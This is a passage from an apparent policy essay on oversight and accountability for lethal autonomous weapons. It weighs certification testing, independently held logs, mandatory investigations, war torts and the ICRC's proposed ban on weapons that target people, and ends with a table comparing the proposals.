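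Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, went further in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), proposing to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before an autonomous weapon could be used against moving or unexpected targets, its makers and buyers would have to prove that it identified such targets significantly better than people do. Cummings pointed out that people were fully in control in 1994, when American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from paying for battlefield accidents, which would give them a financial reason to look for flaws.

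Cummings admitted that engineers did not know how to test such weapons properly. An image-recognition program might identify a school bus on its wheels but not one on its side, which is much more common in war than on ordinary roads. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2019, but Human Rights Watch still argued in 2026 that tests and simulations reveal only some of the ways these systems fail, and that data from one war may not apply to another.

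The number of tests is a problem too. To be 95% confident that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 targets, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A software update could mean repeating some or all of the trials, and an army whose enemy changes tactics every few weeks cannot wait six months for each update. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every update and restrict the weapon to the conditions it had passed. The army would have to keep some of the card secret, because an enemy could exploit a list of the weapon's known failures.

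### Logs that an army cannot withhold

An army that holds the only copy of a log can lose it, change it or classify it. At little cost, the army could send an outside body a hash of each day's log, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents. The army could still refuse to hand over the log itself. To prevent that, the army would have to deposit an encrypted copy with the outside body, perhaps with the key divided so that the body could open it only with a judge's consent.

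The Blackman and Schulz cases give some support for an outside archive, since the video in each case led to charges only after outsiders obtained it. Such an archive would help less with one-way drones, because it could contain only the data that reached the army.

The biggest drawback of a single archive of every attack is that foreign spies could use it to learn how the weapons choose their targets. Keeping copies offline in several places would reduce the risk but not remove it. The government would also appoint the people who run the archive, and a loyal appointee might never ask a judge to open a log. The body therefore needs a duty, as well as the power, to open the log after certain events.

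### Mandatory investigations

A credible report that an attack killed civilians could trigger the duty to investigate. Investigators from outside the armed forces would read the log and question everyone who shaped the attack, including the manufacturer. They would have to publish their findings by a fixed date, leaving out only real secrets. A deadline would matter in a case like Minab, where the findings stayed unpublished for months.

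In the invented example of 1,000 wrongful attacks, the authorities acted on 22. If the chance of a review rose from 30% to 90% and nothing else changed, they would act on 65. If the chance of an independent judgement also rose from 50% to 90%, they would act on 117, or fewer if the additional cases had weaker evidence.

Investigators have to choose between getting people to talk and getting them punished. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which helps the board focus on causes instead of blame. A soldier who expects a murder charge has a strong reason to stay silent, and most of those approached by the British inquiry into SAS raids did so. Armies could run two separate inquiries. One would find out what went wrong and protect what witnesses told it. Prosecutors would run the other, using the logs and their own interviews.

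Investigations could be a very heavy burden in a large war. If an army attacked 1,000 targets a day and 2% of the attacks led to credible reports of civilian deaths, it would need to open 20 investigations a day. Investigators often could not visit the site, and the enemy might invent victims. Britain's Iraq Historic Allegations Team examined thousands of claims against British soldiers and closed in 2017 without a prosecution, after a tribunal had struck off a lawyer who brought many of them. Critics say such inquiries put innocent soldiers through years of needless distress, while victims' supporters say the state failed to pursue its own forces. Starting investigations promptly, with a log that nobody could change, would help with both problems.

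### Compensation without proof of individual guilt

Under Rebecca Crootof's proposed "war torts", the lorry driver's family could claim compensation from the state without proving what the sergeant was thinking. If a tribunal heard their claim and could demand the log, the family might also learn what happened, which could matter to them as much as the money.

But the family could still get nothing if the army's mistake was reasonable and so broke no rule. A no-fault scheme would solve this by paying the family of every civilian an autonomous weapon killed. It would be quicker and kinder, but the tribunal would have no reason to ask whether anyone had been careless.

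Payments would make armies more careful only if they were large enough. Suppose better checks would cost $5 million and prevent 20 deaths. If the state has to pay $100,000 per death, skipping the checks costs it only $2 million. At $300,000 per death, skipping them costs $6 million, so the checks are cheaper.

It is also hard to justify compensating a family whose relatives died in an autonomous attack but not their neighbours, whose relatives died in an ordinary airstrike. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons could encourage an army to use a less accurate bomb because it would not have to compensate the victims. Covering all weapons would avoid both problems, but governments would be much less likely to agree. Compensation does not guarantee accountability either. The families of the Iran Air victims eventually received a settlement, but the Navy punished nobody.

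### Banning autonomous weapons that target people

All these reforms assume that armies will use autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to ban only the ones it considers most unacceptable. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

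The ICRC's main reason is that a machine would have to distinguish active fighters from civilians and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which relying on a machine for this would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killings. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would start using them even though human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

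A second proposed rule would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is nearly always a military target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC would also limit where and for how long these weapons could operate, keep them away from civilians, and require supervision and a way to deactivate them.

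The ban would have covered the 2024 test near Bakhmut if, as seems likely, the drones were looking for people. It would not have covered the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because its target was propane tanks, but the second rule would have covered that attack, since a petrol station is not military by nature. Neither rule would have protected the school in Minab or affected Lavender, because people approved those targets. For such systems, Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. The moratorium would require armies to give up far more than the two rules would.

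The military objection to the ban is serious. Soldiers on foot do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and an army that could not use autonomous weapons against them under jamming might lose ground and lives. But the ban would restrict armies less than it first appears. Pilots could still use guidance software to lock on to a soldier they had already chosen, since the ICRC does not consider that alone enough to make a weapon autonomous. They could also still fly fibre-optic drones. Cummings objects that a ban on offensive autonomous weapons would also rule out future ones that make fewer mistakes than people. Cummings may be right, and a treaty could provide for a review, but that possibility is a weak reason to let today's weapons target people.

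Verification is the harder problem. A drone that attacks tanks may need only a software update to attack people, and inspectors could not know what its owner installed after they examined it. Investigators can sometimes find out afterwards what was installed, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but encryption would usually stop them. A state that obeyed the ban could therefore be at a disadvantage against one that cheated.

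The mine treaty shows both the value and the limits of a ban that is hard to verify. Most countries joined it, and many destroyed their stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might also restrain many armies, but not the ones most likely to use them. It would still make investigations simpler, because investigators would only have to show that the weapon was designed or used to attack people, rather than decide whether a commander's judgement was "appropriate".

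Governments are a long way from adopting a binding treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that November's review conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### What each proposal would provide

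The table shows which conditions for supervision and accountability each proposal would help to meet if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Supervision | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Time | A record of waivers |
| Limit on targets per reviewer | Time; independent information if a second source is compulsory | Little |
| Planted false targets | Competence | A record of how many mistakes reviewers miss |
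| Protection for refusers | Authority to refuse | A record of who overrode a doubt |
| Battlefield maps | None during the attack | A record of who cleared each area and why |
| Meaningful human command | Little without a radio link | A duty to answer, but spread across a unit |
| Certification | Competence, through knowledge of the weapon's limits | A record of known flaws |
| Independently held logs | None | A record that outsiders can obtain |
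| Mandatory investigation | None directly | An independent reviewer and a duty to answer |
| War torts | None directly | Financial consequences for the state |
| Ban on targeting people | Replaces supervision for these weapons | A clearer rule, but no reviewer |
| ICRC limits on other autonomous weapons | A means to stop the attack, if the link works | Limits that a reviewer can check against a log |
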